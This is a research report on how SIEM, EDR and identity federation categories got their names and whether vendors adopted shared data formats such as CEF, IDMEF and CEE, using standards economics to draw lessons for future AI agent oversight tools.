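# Open specifications and vendor products in the making of cybersecurity categories, and what the record suggests for AI agent oversight tools

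## What defines a security product category: names, formats and specifications

Organisations buy cybersecurity software by product category, a named class of products that buyers compare with one another. The names are mostly acronyms, such as SIEM and EDR. In some categories the vendors share a technical standard, so their products can exchange data. In others they follow one leading vendor's format, or share nothing, and each customer pays to have the data translated. Makers of agent oversight tools, which record, check, limit or stop what AI agents do, now face the same choice. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself. An open specification is a published technical description that anyone may implement and no vendor can change alone. The older security categories offer some evidence on whether an open specification can still shape agent oversight tools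 before every vendor has its own incompatible records and controls.

### What the products do

Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from systems across a network in one place and compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). For example, a clerk's account might open a mailbox from London at 9:00 and connect to the company's remote-access gateway from Singapore at 9:20. Neither log looks odd by itself, but a SIEM that holds both can compare the times and locations and raise an alert, because nobody could travel that far in twenty minutes.

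Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the computers themselves, called endpoints. *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, by the vendor Sophos, explains that a small program on each device records activity, and security staff use the record to investigate and to isolate a compromised machine. This program is also called an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI. In a typical case, an employee opens a fake invoice, which starts a command program that downloads a file. The EDR software records each step, so an analyst can see what happened and cut the laptop off from the network before the intruder reaches another computer.

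Identity federation lets one organisation accept logins vouched for by another. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical guidance on the subject, gives a workplace example. An agency wants all its employees to use a service run by an outside company. An employee logs in at the agency's identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts. The identity provider then sends the outside service, known as the relying party, a signed statement about the account, called an assertion. The relying party checks the signature and lets the employee in without a second password. In this example, the identity provider also creates the accounts at the service in advance and updates them when staff join or leave.

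Federation products need an agreed message format to work, because the sender and the receiver belong to different organisations. Temoshok and colleagues mention two common formats, one from the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) and one from OpenID Connect. A SIEM can work without an agreed format if somebody writes translators, and an EDR product can do most of its work inside a single vendor's software.

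### Two senses of "defining a category"

Defining a category can mean agreeing on its name and boundary, so that buyers know which products to shortlist. It can also mean agreeing on the interface through which products exchange data, so that one product can use another's records. A market can have an agreed name and boundary for many years without a shared interface.

SIEM, for example, became the common name for a 'product category even though the data formats involved had not converged. *Toward the Integration of Cyber and Physical Security Monitoring Systems*, published in 2021, sixteen years after the name appeared, groups five labels under it, including enterprise security management and enterprise event management. The paper also notes that the devices feeding a SIEM usually save their data in different proprietary formats.

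Gartner is the best-known industry analyst, a firm that names product categories, ranks vendors and advises buyers. It defines the security information and event management (SIEM) market by the customer's need to analyse event data in real time, and to store and report on logs for incident response and compliance. It adds that the data "may be normalized", meaning translated from its original form into one event schema, an agreed set of field names and meanings. A vendor can meet this definition with its own schema. Temoshok and colleagues, by contrast, treat the protocol and the assertion as part of the definition of federation.

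### Who fixes the name

The Gartner analysts Amrit Williams and Mark Nicolett introduced the name SIEM in 2005. The report usually cited for it, *Improve IT Security With Vulnerability Management* (2 May 2005), is about a related subject, finding and fixing known weaknesses. TechTarget's *The history, evolution and current state of SIEM* recounts that vendors were already combining two older kinds of software because customers had more alerts from firewalls, antivirus programs and intrusion detectors than they could sort by hand. The new name joined the names of those two kinds, and *Magic Quadrant for Security Information and Event Management* (Nicolett and Kavanagh, 2011) still defined the category as security information management (log management and compliance reporting) plus security event management (real-time monitoring and incident handling).

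The Magic Quadrant is Gartner's periodic chart of a market, which sorts vendors into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players. It does much to set the boundary of a product category, and it influences researchers as well as buyers. *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM)* (González-Granadillo, González-Zarzosa and Diaz, 2021), a survey in an academic journal, took its table of vendors from a decade of Magic Quadrants and left out commercial and open-source products that had not met Gartner's criteria, so a product missing from the chart was likely to be missing from the scholarly record too. The survey also reports that two other firms that compare SIEM products, TechTarget and Info-Tech, use the Magic Quadrant as their baseline.

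A product category can keep changing after an analyst names it. Eight years after the term SIEM was coined, the trade publication SC Media (2013) wrote that what goes into a SIEM was "not quite so well-defined" as it had been. González-Granadillo and colleagues found that very few vendors appeared in every edition of the chart from 2010 to 2020, and several later entrants brought a newer feature, the statistical analysis of users' behaviour.

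The naming of EDR is better documented, because the man who named it wrote down his reasons. Chuvakin (2013), then a Gartner analyst, settled on "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" in July of that year after what he called a "long agonizing process" of talks with vendors, enterprises and other analysts. "Endpoint" distinguished the tools from those that watch the network, although he conceded that some people would not count a server as an endpoint. "Threat" was broader than malware or officially declared incidents. "Detection and response" covered the two things customers did with the tools. He included CarbonBlack, CrowdStrike and Mandiant's tools in the category, and acknowledged that the products differed in how much analysis they ran on the device and how much on a central server.

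Chuvakin also explained what fell outside the category. He assigned tools for copying a full disk to traditional computer forensics, and he thought the newer products for blocking attacks on endpoints deserved their own category, which he declined to name. For broader suites such as Tanium, he said the label could apply to the relevant functions but not to the whole product. He did not discuss a format for exchanging records between these products. By 2015 the word "threat" had been dropped from the label, and the tools were called endpoint detection and response (EDR). The post is Chuvakin's own account, and he reposted it years later partly to remind people that he had invented the term, but its detail makes it more useful than most origin stories.

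Vendors then took up the vocabulary. After Gartner published a comparison of EDR products in June 2016, which Chuvakin co-wrote, CrowdStrike advertised that its product had all of the capabilities Gartner laid out. Cisco publicly compared its own endpoint product with Gartner's definitions and concluded that it had some qualities of an endpoint protection platform (software meant mainly to block attacks) but fitted EDR best. Marketing pages like these show that vendors found the analyst's terms worth using, but they are weak evidence that the terms changed what vendors built. Separate research on how analysts shape markets addresses that question.

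Vendors as well as analysts can name a category, though buyers may still put the analyst's definition into their tenders. Nir Zuk of the security company Palo Alto Networks coined "extended detection and response" (XDR) in 2018 for products that combine signals from endpoints, networks and other sources. Gartner has since published a definition of XDR.

### How products come to share an interface

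Even small differences between systems show the need for a shared interface. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of two logs that record a connection's source network address under different field names, "src_ip" and "sourceAddress". Software that searches for one name will miss the other until somebody maps the two together. Clocks in different time zones cause similar trouble, and SIEM products generally use different search languages. González-Granadillo and colleagues write that SIEM deployment focuses first on writing ad hoc collectors and translators, and only then on the rules that find attacks.

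If 20 kinds of device each write data in their own format and 5 SIEM products each use their own schema, the industry needs 20 × 5 = 100 translators. With one common schema, it needs 20 + 5 = 25. A market is fragmented when buyers need a separate translation or integration for every product they use.

A common interface can come from a standards body, an organisation with a formal procedure for agreeing on specifications. The consortium OASIS, for example, developed SAML. A group of vendors can also agree on a specification and publish it, as Amazon Web Services, Splunk and others did in 2022 with an event schema, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework. Or a single vendor can publish the format its own product uses, and other companies adopt it because customers already use that product. The Common Event Format, from the SIEM vendor ArcSight, is an example. A format that becomes common through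 market use, without a standards body's decision, is a de facto standard.

A platform owner can set a common format more directly, because rival vendors don't have to agree on it. Apple provides a programming interface through which security products on a Mac receive information about what other programs are doing, and vendors who want that information take it in the form Apple supplies. But this kind of interface governs only the data that goes into a security product. Each vendor still chooses the format of the records its product creates, so products that receive data in the same format can produce records in different ones.

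Finally, a category may have no shared interface, and this can happen without anyone deciding it. If each product can do its main job alone, vendors have little reason to agree on one, and the burden falls on customers who own several products.

### What makes a specification open

A specification can be open in one respect and closed in another, because "open" can refer to who may read and implement it, what patent holders may charge, or who may change the text.

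The nearest thing to an agreed definition is OpenStand, a set of principles that five internet and engineering bodies signed on 29 August 2012. *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Jaffe and colleagues, 2013) lists the signatories as the IEEE Standards Association, the Internet Architecture Board, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Internet Society and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C (2012) lists the five principles as cooperation between standards organisations, adherence to principles, collective empowerment, availability and voluntary adoption. The second, adherence to principles, is the most relevant to who may change a specification because it covers due process, consensus, transparency, balance and openness of participation.

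OpenStand's signatories agreed that specifications should be accessible to all for implementation, but the patent terms may range from royalty-free to "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" (FRAND), which permits a fee. A large vendor can pay a fee per copy, but volunteers who give their software away have no sales to pay it from and often cannot count the copies. A specification that is free to read may still require a patent licence. Temoshok and colleagues' guidelines are free to download, but they include a notice that patent holders had no duty to disclose their patents, that the agency did not search for patents itself, and that it does not promise implementers can do without a licence.

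A vendor's published format usually falls short of being open because the vendor controls changes to it. ArcSight let anyone write software for its format but kept the right to change it. Hewlett-Packard bought ArcSight in 2010, the business went to Micro Focus some years later, and OpenText acquired Micro Focus in 2023. A rival that had built on the format had no say in how it changed or who owned it.

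OpenStand's fifth principle is that adoption is voluntary and the market determines success, so a specification can meet every criterion for openness and still have no users.

Five venues matter most for security specifications. They differ chiefly in who gets a say.

| Venue | What it is | Who decides | A security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Volunteer body for internet protocols, with no membership fee | Working groups that anyone may join, by rough consensus | TLS, the encryption behind secure websites |
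| OASIS | Consortium with paying members, many of them companies | Technical committees of members, by vote | SAML |
| MITRE | US non-profit that runs research centres for the government | MITRE staff, with government sponsors and outside advisers | CVE, the numbering of known software flaws |
| Linux Foundation | Non-profit, with company funding, that hosts open-source projects | Each project's own maintainers or steering group | Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, since 2024 |
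| ITU (International Telecommunication Union) | United Nations agency | Member governments, with companies in the technical work | X.509, the format of digital certificates |

Of the bodies in the table, only the IETF was among the five original signatories of OpenStand. MITRE differs from the others because it maintains widely used lists and vocabularies but is not a standards body in the ordinary sense. The choice of venue also affects how a specification develops. A Linux Foundation project can publish working code along with the text, whereas an ITU text has the backing of governments and must be acceptable to them.

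### What the evidence can support

Several kinds of evidence bear on why some categories gained a shared interface and others did not. Economic theory gives reasons to expect a particular outcome under stated conditions. Case histories record who published what and when, and which vendors followed. Experiments and product tests can show whether products that claim to follow a specification work together, but not why their makers adopted it. Buyer surveys record what customers say they want. For agent oversight tools, the only evidence is the state of the market in 2026, and whether they will gain a shared interface is not yet settled.

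This report relies mostly on the histories of only six security fields that can be compared: SIEM, EDR, identity federation, vulnerability identifiers, threat intelligence and network access control. Suppose that four yes-or-no conditions affect the outcome, such as whether the product needs a partner in another organisation, whether one company owns the platform, whether a large buyer insists on a standard, and whether the specification came before the products. These conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. If federation succeeded with several conditions in its favour, we cannot tell from its history alone which of them contributed to its success.

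The six cases are not a fair sample either. Categories that never got a name are hard to find afterwards, for the same reason that products outside the Magic Quadrant dropped out of the SIEM survey. Some of the same vendors, buyers and analysts also appear in more than one case, so a habit of the security industry could look like a general rule about standards.

Even with only a few cases, one clear exception disproves a claim such as "an open specification always loses once vendors have products on sale". If the documents show that a buyer made a standard a condition of purchase and vendors implemented it soon afterwards, that is fair evidence that the pressure worked in that case. Applying this to agent oversight tools also requires arguing that a buyer with the same power exists in the new market.

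## What theory predicts about standards and product categories

Economists developed most of the theory of standards in the 1980s, using telephones, computers and video games as examples. They were not thinking about security products, so they did not tailor their predictions to the six cases. Sociologists and management scholars later studied how product categories get their names.

### Who pays for the translators

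In a market with 40 kinds of log source, such as firewalls and mail servers, and 5 competing analysis tools, a shared event schema cuts the number of translators from 200 (40 × 5) to 45 (40 + 5).

That saves 155 translators, but much of the saving goes to people who have little influence over the decision. A customer with one analysis tool needs 40 translators without a shared schema and 41 with one. The customer benefits only when it runs a second tool (80 translators without the schema, 42 with it) or wants to replace the first. Buyers may therefore have little reason to ask for a shared schema when they sign the contract, and may discover its value when they try to switch tools.

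The five tool vendors have already paid for their translators. A sixth vendor would have to write 40 to match them, but only one if there were a shared schema. If each translator takes ten working days, that is 400 days of work instead of 10. The established vendors' translators therefore help them by keeping competitors out. Makers of log sources have more to gain from a schema, because it cuts the number of translators a new firewall needs from five to one.

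Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in their economics survey *Four Paths to Compatibility*, note that the cost of a converter typically falls on whoever benefits from it or on a third party who expects to charge for it. In security that would mean tool vendors, consultants and the customer's own engineers. The one real advantage of converters is that nobody has to agree on a common format first, but they can lose information, and they break. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of device drivers, which translate between an operating system and hardware such as a printer, and which many engineers regard as the most common cause of system failures.

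An open specification requires no fewer translators than a leading vendor's format. If all 40 sources write in the leader's format and the other four tools are adapted to read it, the market needs 40 + 4 = 44 translators, one fewer than with a neutral schema. The case for an open specification must therefore rest on other grounds, mainly who controls later changes.

### When two vendors both stay proprietary

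A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use compatible products. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as with computers, where a popular machine attracts more software. Identity federation has direct effects, because a login is more useful when more services accept it. A SIEM has mostly indirect effects, because a widely used schema attracts more log sources and more ready-made detection rules. An EDR product can do most of its work without other products, so compatibility adds less.

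Network effects make a shared specification valuable, but they don't guarantee that vendors will adopt it. Suppose two vendors of similar size, A and B, each decide whether to keep their own format or adopt an open specification. The table shows invented yearly profits in millions, with A's first and B's second.

| | B keeps its own format | B adopts the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its own format | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
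| A adopts the specification | 0, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each vendor earns the most, 5, if both adopt. But a vendor that adopts alone pays for the engineering and gets no compatible partner, so it earns 0. If A expects B to keep its own format, A should keep its own too, and B reasons the same way. Both can then end up earning 2 instead of 5. Given these numbers, A should adopt only if it thinks B is more likely than not to adopt.

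A vendor whose customers already use its old format has a harder choice, because it must also convert their stored records, saved searches and detection rules. If that costs an extra 1 million, vendor A should adopt only when it is more than 75% sure that vendor B will too. Delaying standardisation therefore makes the next vendor's decision harder, even if everyone agrees that the specification is good.

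Economists use the term excess inertia for an industry's failure to adopt a new standard that its firms would all prefer. In the model in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner 1985), firms that all prefer a new standard will switch if they know the others prefer it too, but may all wait if they are unsure. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner 1986) adds that when users must move gradually, the early ones bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. It also describes the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which new users rush to a new standard and leave the owners of old equipment stranded.

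The inertia disappears if a product is nearly worthless without a partner. Suppose a federation vendor earns 0 by keeping its own format, because no other organisation can accept its logins. Adopting the shared format is then worthwhile if there is any chance that the other side will adopt it too, since the vendor has nothing to lose. On this reasoning, identity federation should have gained a shared interface more easily than EDR, and the reason has little to do with the quality of either specification.

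Vendors may also agree that they want a standard but disagree about which one. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, model two firms that each gain a benefit *c* if both use the same technology and a private benefit *b* from using their own, for example because they own patents on it or have already built it. If *c* is larger than *b* and neither firm will give way for certain, each picks its own technology with probability (*b* + *c*) / (2*c*). With *c* = 4 and *b* = 1, they end up with the same technology about 47% of the time. With *b* = 3, this falls to about 22%, and each firm can expect to earn 3.5, less than the 4 it would earn if both agreed to use the other firm's technology.

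In all these cases the vendors want to be compatible but fail to achieve it, so meetings, public commitments or a trusted neutral party could help. If A instead earned 6 by keeping its format while B adopted the specification, perhaps by importing B's records and winning B's customers, A would do better to keep its format whatever B did. Better communication won't fix this problem, which Simcoe and Watson call strategic incompatibility.

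### Why a leader resists and a challenger asks

Katz and Shapiro explain which vendor is likely to be in that position. In their model, customers will pay more for a product they expect many others to use. They count the users of two products together if the products are compatible and separately if not. The following numbers, chosen for illustration, satisfy the model's equations for a market with one large and one small vendor.

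| | Incompatible products | Compatible products |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's sales | 6 | 5 |
| Challenger's sales | 2 | 5 |
| Leader's profit | 36 | 25 |
| Challenger's profit | 4 | 25 |
| Customers' gain | 32 | 50 |

Compatibility raises total sales from 8 to 10 and the combined gain to vendors and customers from 72 to 100. But the leader's profit falls by 11, because customers no longer pay extra for its larger user base. If the vendors can become compatible only by agreeing on a standard, the leader can veto it.

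The challenger gains 21, so it could pay the leader 15 to agree and both would be better off. Such payments are rare. Standards bodies often limit bargaining over money, partly because they fear breaking competition law.

The challenger can instead build an adapter that reads the leader's data. It needs nobody's consent and would be willing to spend up to 21. The leader can respond by blocking the adapter. Farrell and Simcoe recount how Atari built a converter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, and Nintendo blocked the converter by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in each new game.

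The model assumes the two products differ only in their number of users, which exaggerates what a leading security vendor would lose if its records became portable. If its software catches more attacks, it would presumably keep some of its lead. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) found that firms with similar numbers of existing customers choose compatibility, as long as network effects are not too strong. In their model, if one firm pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller one cuts its prices to close the gap, which can restore compatibility. Vendors should therefore find it easier to agree on compatibility when several are of similar size than when one dominates the market.

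Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, describe firms as choosing between a battle to establish a standard and ordinary competition within one. Firms may disagree about which they prefer. Shapiro and Varian (1999), in *The Art of Standards Wars*, draw tactics for the battle from historical examples. The main ones are to sign up early customers quickly and to persuade everyone else that the outcome is settled, since customers who expect a format to win will choose it. An announcement can therefore influence customers before any product exists. Farrell and Simcoe cite research showing that the early announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, temporarily slowed sales of DVD players. A security vendor that announces support for a common schema might be committing to it or merely encouraging customers to wait, and only working exports would show which.

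Leaders do welcome some kinds of openness, however. Farrell and Simcoe distinguish vertical compatibility, which lets other companies supply add-ons for a product, from horizontal compatibility, which lets a rival product use those same add-ons. Microsoft has long welcomed independent developers to Windows, but a program written for Windows doesn't run on a rival system without extra work. Similarly, a leading SIEM vendor has reason to publish the format in which it accepts logs, because every new source makes its tool more useful. It has much less reason to help customers move their stored records and detection rules elsewhere. In the cases, then, whether a leader supports open formats matters less than whether those formats let data into its product or out of it.

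A vendor that wants to avoid compatibility can be hard to tell from one that simply prefers its own design. Simcoe and Watson suggest watching whether the vendor changes its format each time a rival manages to read it, which would show that it is avoiding compatibility. They expect such a vendor's products to be only partly and intermittently compatible with rivals' until the incentives change, for example because a court or a major customer insists on a standard.

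Economists disagree about how much of this calls for intervention. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. Liebowitz and Margolis object that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the supposed failures, and that other economists assumed the problem when they built their models. Their argument has some force where one company owns the interface, because that company has reason to make the whole system valuable. It is weaker where the providers of dozens of log sources, several tool vendors and thousands of customers would all have to sign contracts with one another.

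### How commercial stakes slow a committee

Vendors can agree on a common standard through a standards body, or one firm can commit to a standard in the market and others can follow. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two routes. Its models suggest that committees reach a common standard more often but take longer. A combination, in which firms negotiate in committee but remain free to move first, can do better than either.

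Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured one cause of the delay at the IETF, the volunteer body that develops internet protocols. Between 1993 and 2001, the share of participants from private companies rose from roughly 50% to over 80%. Simcoe expected agreement to slow as companies gained more from having their own technology chosen. Simply comparing earlier and later years would have been misleading, because the technical problems might also have become harder.

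Simcoe got around this problem by using the IETF's two kinds of document. Some become official standards, which companies are expected to follow exactly. Others are informational or experimental, carry no endorsement and give companies little to fight over. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same working group, so a slow chairman or a difficult technology should delay both. Simcoe compared how much each kind slowed as company participation rose and treated the difference as the effect of commercial conflict.

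In the manuscript version, Simcoe (2010) started from 3,521 drafts submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003. Official standards took 774 days on average from first draft to final revision, and unendorsed documents took 595. Simcoe measured company participation from the e-mail addresses on each working group's mailing list. Each additional percentage point of participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document. Company participation rose 30 points in the 1990s, which corresponds to about eight months of added time.

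The figure depends on the method. Comparing only documents from the same working group gives 5.4 days per point, and correcting for drafts that authors may have moved from one track to the other gives 12.3. The same 30-point rise would mean anything from about five months to a year. The effect was largest for applications and transport protocols, where companies were building new products, and small or absent for some of the older layers of the network. Event schemas describe what security products record and display, so they probably resemble the applications more than the older layers.

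Standards with an academic or non-profit author took three to six months longer in most of the estimates, again relative to unendorsed documents. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to trade, since they couldn't offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee. A university or government laboratory may therefore write a good first draft of a security specification and still need vendors to get it approved.

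The study measured time to publication, not adoption. The IETF also had very few competitors at the time. A vendor that loses an argument about a security schema can take its proposal to another consortium or start one, so conflict might produce two specifications instead of delaying one.

A neutral party can shorten the process. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model a committee as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. They find that an outsider with the power to break the deadlock can improve the result, even without knowing which proposal is better. In security, the obvious candidates for this role are large customers and governments. They would only need to name one of the proposed formats and refuse to buy products that don't support it.

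### What a category name changes

The economic models assume that everyone already knows which products compete, but in SIEM and EDR, Gartner's analysts had to decide that first. *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool* (2009), by the sociologists of technology Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, studies how such decisions affect a market by examining how Gartner produces its Magic Quadrant chart and how buyers and vendors respond to it. A buyer can test a product but can't easily test whether its maker will still be competent and inventive in five years, so the chart's scores for such qualities influence buyers. Pollock and Williams concluded that the chart reshapes the market it describes, because vendors work to improve their position on it and buyers use it to draw up shortlists.

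Their evidence is qualitative and concerns business software in general, so it can't show how much a particular ranking changed a particular product. It does suggest how a category could mature without a shared format. If the analyst's criteria reward detection, reporting and vision, vendors will invest in those. A criterion such as "exports all records in a common schema" would also give them a reason to invest in compatibility. Without one, an engineer who proposes compatibility has to justify it on other grounds.

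*Perfect Timing?* (Suarez, Grodal and Gotsopoulos, 2015) argues that the best time for a company to enter a new industry is after a dominant category emerges but before a dominant design does. The dominant category is the label and concept that most people use for the products, and the dominant design is the arrangement of features that most products eventually share. Earlier research had concentrated on the design and held that the opportunity for newcomers ends once it appears. The paper added the category to this account. Before the label settles, buyers don't know what the products are, and after the design settles, newcomers must compete with established producers on scale and cost.

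Their argument concerns companies, but it could plausibly apply to specifications too. Before a category has a name, specification writers can't be sure which products to cover or which vendors to invite. After the leading products have settled on their own formats, every vendor has an installed base to convert, and the threshold in the two-vendor game rises. A specification would therefore have its best chance soon after the name catches on. Nobody has tested this extension of the theory on security products. The theory also gives no length for the period, so its length can only be judged from the dates in the case histories.

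### The case against standardising early

If delay makes agreement harder, that is a reason to write a specification as early as possible. The argument against doing so is that nobody understands a new product well enough to standardise it, and that an early specification will lock everyone into a bad design. The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David presented as an inferior layout that survived because so many typists had learned it.

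Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence about keyboards. They expect markets to move to a better technology whenever the benefit exceeds the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that historical cases can settle whether markets do this. A test would require finding markets where chance gave a clearly worse design the early lead, then checking whether users switched away from it.

The two-vendor game supports part of the objection. Once vendors have adopted a specification, each will hesitate to be the only one to abandon it, even for something better. But the same applies to a leading vendor's format. Refusing to standardise early doesn't keep the design open to change for long if customers then settle on one company's field names, which other vendors will have had no say in.

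A more practical difficulty is finding someone to write an early specification. Farrell and Simcoe note that companies have little reason to contribute technology before they see money in it, so the work depends heavily on universities and government laboratories. Those contributors may have less vested interest, but also less experience of what customers will need. In Simcoe's model of committees, some delay is worthwhile because proposals improve while the members argue.

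Standards bodies can reduce the risk by standardising less. They sometimes agree on a partial framework and leave room for each vendor's own fields, which makes translators easier to write later. The IETF's experimental documents serve a similar purpose. The IETF published one proposal for managing network congestion as an experimental document, without endorsing it, so that engineers could try it, and people later resubmitted the ideas as a standard. In a security schema, fields for the time of an event, the account involved and the address of the machine are unlikely to need redefining within five years, but a field for the severity of a new kind of attack might. The objection to standardising early is persuasive for fields like severity, but it gives little reason to wait before agreeing on a timestamp.

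### Predictions for the cases

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Products that need a partner in another organisation gain a shared interface sooner than products that work alone. | Federation products stayed incompatible for many years, or EDR vendors agreed on a common format early without outside pressure. |
| A dominant vendor opens the interfaces that bring data in and is slow to open those that let data out. | A vendor far ahead of its rivals led the work on portable records. |
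| Challengers, or several vendors of similar size, sponsor common schemas. | Challengers defended their own formats while the leader asked for a neutral one. |
| Agreement takes longer once vendors have products to protect. | Vendors with large installed bases agreed as quickly as those that had not yet shipped. |
| A large buyer or platform owner can end a deadlock by insisting on one interface. | Such a buyer insisted, and vendors ignored it or complied only on paper. |
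| A category can keep its name for years without a shared format if analysts do not rank vendors on compatibility. | A shared format regularly followed the name without pressure from buyers, analysts or platform owners. |
| Early specifications last if they are small and easy to extend. | Detailed early specifications survived unchanged, or small ones failed just as often. |

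## Case history: log formats and SIEM

SIEM software analyses records that other companies' products write, so a shared event schema would have been useful from the start. Researchers had been trying to write one for several years when Gartner's analysts named the category in 2005, but no schema had broad vendor support until 2022.

### Syslog and IDMEF

Eric Allman wrote syslog in the 1980s as part of the Sendmail mail program, and other Unix programmers later used it for their own software. A program hands syslog a line of text, and syslog stores the line or sends it to another machine. A server that rejects a password might produce this one:

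```
<86>Dec  5 10:15:32 web01 sshd[4721]: Failed password for maria from 203.0.113.7 port 52144 ssh2
```

The number 86 is 10 × 8 + 6, where 10 marks a security message and 6 marks it as informational. The time, the machine and the program come next, and the programmer chose the rest of the text. Another login component on the same machine might record the same rejection as "authentication failure; rhost=203.0.113.7 user=maria". Both lines are valid syslog, but a SIEM needs a separate pattern to read each.

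The IETF described syslog in 2001, in an informational document that recorded what existing programs did. Andrew Hay, an analyst at 451 Research, wrote in Dark Reading (2012) that the document essentially declared syslog the de facto standard for sending logs. In 2009 the IETF published a stricter version, with complete timestamps and a place for named values. It defined only a few names, such as those for the sender's address and clock accuracy, and let vendors invent the rest. Vendors that followed the new version exactly could therefore still use different names for the same thing, such as "user", "acct" or "login" for an account.

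The IETF also tried to standardise the meaning of security alerts. The Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF), which grew out of research for the US military, set out how an intrusion detector should describe an alert, including the kind of attack, its source and its target. The IETF published it in 2007 as an experimental document. The open-source SIEM Prelude used it, but none of the leading vendors made it their main format. Hay wrote, with slight exaggeration, that it "was never really adopted by anyone".

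MITRE gave one explanation in the *Frequently Asked Questions* about its own later schema. It objected that IDMEF forced everyone to use XML, a text format that wraps each value in labelled tags and that MITRE considered too bulky to send by syslog. A firewall maker would therefore have needed a second delivery system as well as a new message format. MITRE was promoting a competing schema, but the extra work was real. IDMEF also covered alerts from intrusion detectors but not everyday logs from mail servers or databases, so a SIEM vendor that adopted it would still have needed most of its translators.

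Engineers are still developing IDMEF. *IDMEFv2* (2026), a draft of a second version, describes many kinds of incidents and leaves raw events to other schemas.

### Why ArcSight's format spread

In the mid-2000s ArcSight, then a leading SIEM vendor, published the Common Event Format (CEF). A CEF message has seven header fields separated by vertical bars, followed by key-value pairs with short keys, such as "src" for the source address. Because CEF fits inside an ordinary syslog message, a firewall maker whose product already sent syslog could support it by changing the text of each line.

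The firewall maker had a good reason to write its logs in CEF, because it wanted to sell to ArcSight's customers. ArcSight gained too, because it didn't have to maintain a separate translator for each device that wrote CEF. The two companies didn't need any other SIEM vendor's agreement. Once many devices wrote CEF, ArcSight's rivals could read all their logs with one translator, which gave device makers another reason to support the format.

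CEF fits the prediction that a dominant vendor opens the interfaces that bring data in. It helped customers feed data into ArcSight's product, but it didn't help them move their detection rules to another one. The evidence for its early spread is mostly anecdotal. Chuvakin (2011), who blogged about log standards for years before he named EDR at Gartner, noticed in February 2010 that many people reached his blog by searching for "common event format", a sign that people wanted the format. They couldn't simply download the specification, so he directed them to a page where they could ask ArcSight for it by e-mail.

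A large company could publish a log format without getting it widely adopted. Hay listed five vendor formats besides CEF, including one from Cisco and the XML-based Common Base Event from IBM, a much larger company than ArcSight. ArcSight had both a simple format and a product that device makers wanted their devices to send logs to, and this history doesn't show how much each contributed to CEF's adoption.

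The Log Event Extended Format (LEEF) came from Q1 Labs, which made the QRadar SIEM and which IBM bought in 2011. It closely resembles CEF. Both use "src" for the source address, but the source port is "spt" in CEF and "srcPort" in LEEF. A device maker with customers on both products had to write both formats or let one of the SIEM vendors translate, though two formats were still far easier to support than a dozen.

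CEF left much of a message's meaning up to the vendor that wrote it. It has six spare text fields, "cs1" to "cs6", for anything the standard keys don't cover. One firewall vendor may use "cs1" for the name of a rule, while another uses it for the category of a website. Each vendor should add a label, but an analyst searching for blocked gambling sites still needs to know which field each vendor uses.

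CEF has outlasted ArcSight's lead in the SIEM market. Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, still accepts CEF messages and stores them in a dedicated table. Device makers could rely on the format because ArcSight and its successive owners did not change its basic layout.

### Common Event Expression

Common Event Expression (CEE), which MITRE coordinated, was the most ambitious attempt at an open log schema. Chuvakin, who sat on its editorial board, wrote in August 2010 that the team had been working for nearly five years. That puts the start in late 2005 or early 2006, only months after Gartner named SIEM. According to the theory of timing in the previous section, this should have been a good time to start an open schema.

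The board released a white paper in June 2008 that divided the problem into four parts: a taxonomy for classifying events, a syntax for recording them, a transport for sending the records, and advice on which events a product should log.

MITRE's taxonomy would assign an event to the same type whether a product called it a "user login", a "user logon" or a "user authentication". Each type combined an action, an object and a status, such as login, user and failure. A separate data dictionary defined the fields for details such as the time and the account. MITRE compared the taxonomy to a newspaper headline and these details to the story underneath. A customer could use the types to count failed logins across every product without knowing the wording each one used.

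MITRE kept these parts separate because it thought people would agree more easily on one topic at a time than on a single document of over 100 pages. It also wanted to avoid IDMEF's mistake of tying the meaning of a record to one syntax. CEE therefore allowed several syntaxes, and a product didn't have to support them all. Vendors could add their own fields, but other CEE products were supposed to ignore any field name they didn't recognise.

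Progress was slow. Chuvakin said the white paper had been "in approval" for longer than it took to write. In August 2009 the team reported that it had settled many of the disputes over taxonomy and formats, and it hoped to have a proposal that the community could accept by the end of that year. It missed that target. A year later, an update to the mailing list began with an assurance that CEE was not dead, and a few days after that MITRE published version 0.5 of its architecture overview.

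MITRE released four detailed CEE specifications, covering the overview, the event profile, the syntax (with encodings in XML and in JSON, a more compact text format) and the transport. Version 1.0-alpha appeared in February 2012 and 1.0-beta1 that August, according to MITRE's *News and Events* (2012). Red Hat started Project Lumberjack to implement CEE in open-source software, with support from the companies behind rsyslog and syslog-ng, two widely used syslog programs. In April 2012 a Network World article listed Cisco, HP/ArcSight, McAfee and Microsoft among CEE's participants, which means ArcSight was helping to write the neutral schema while promoting its own.

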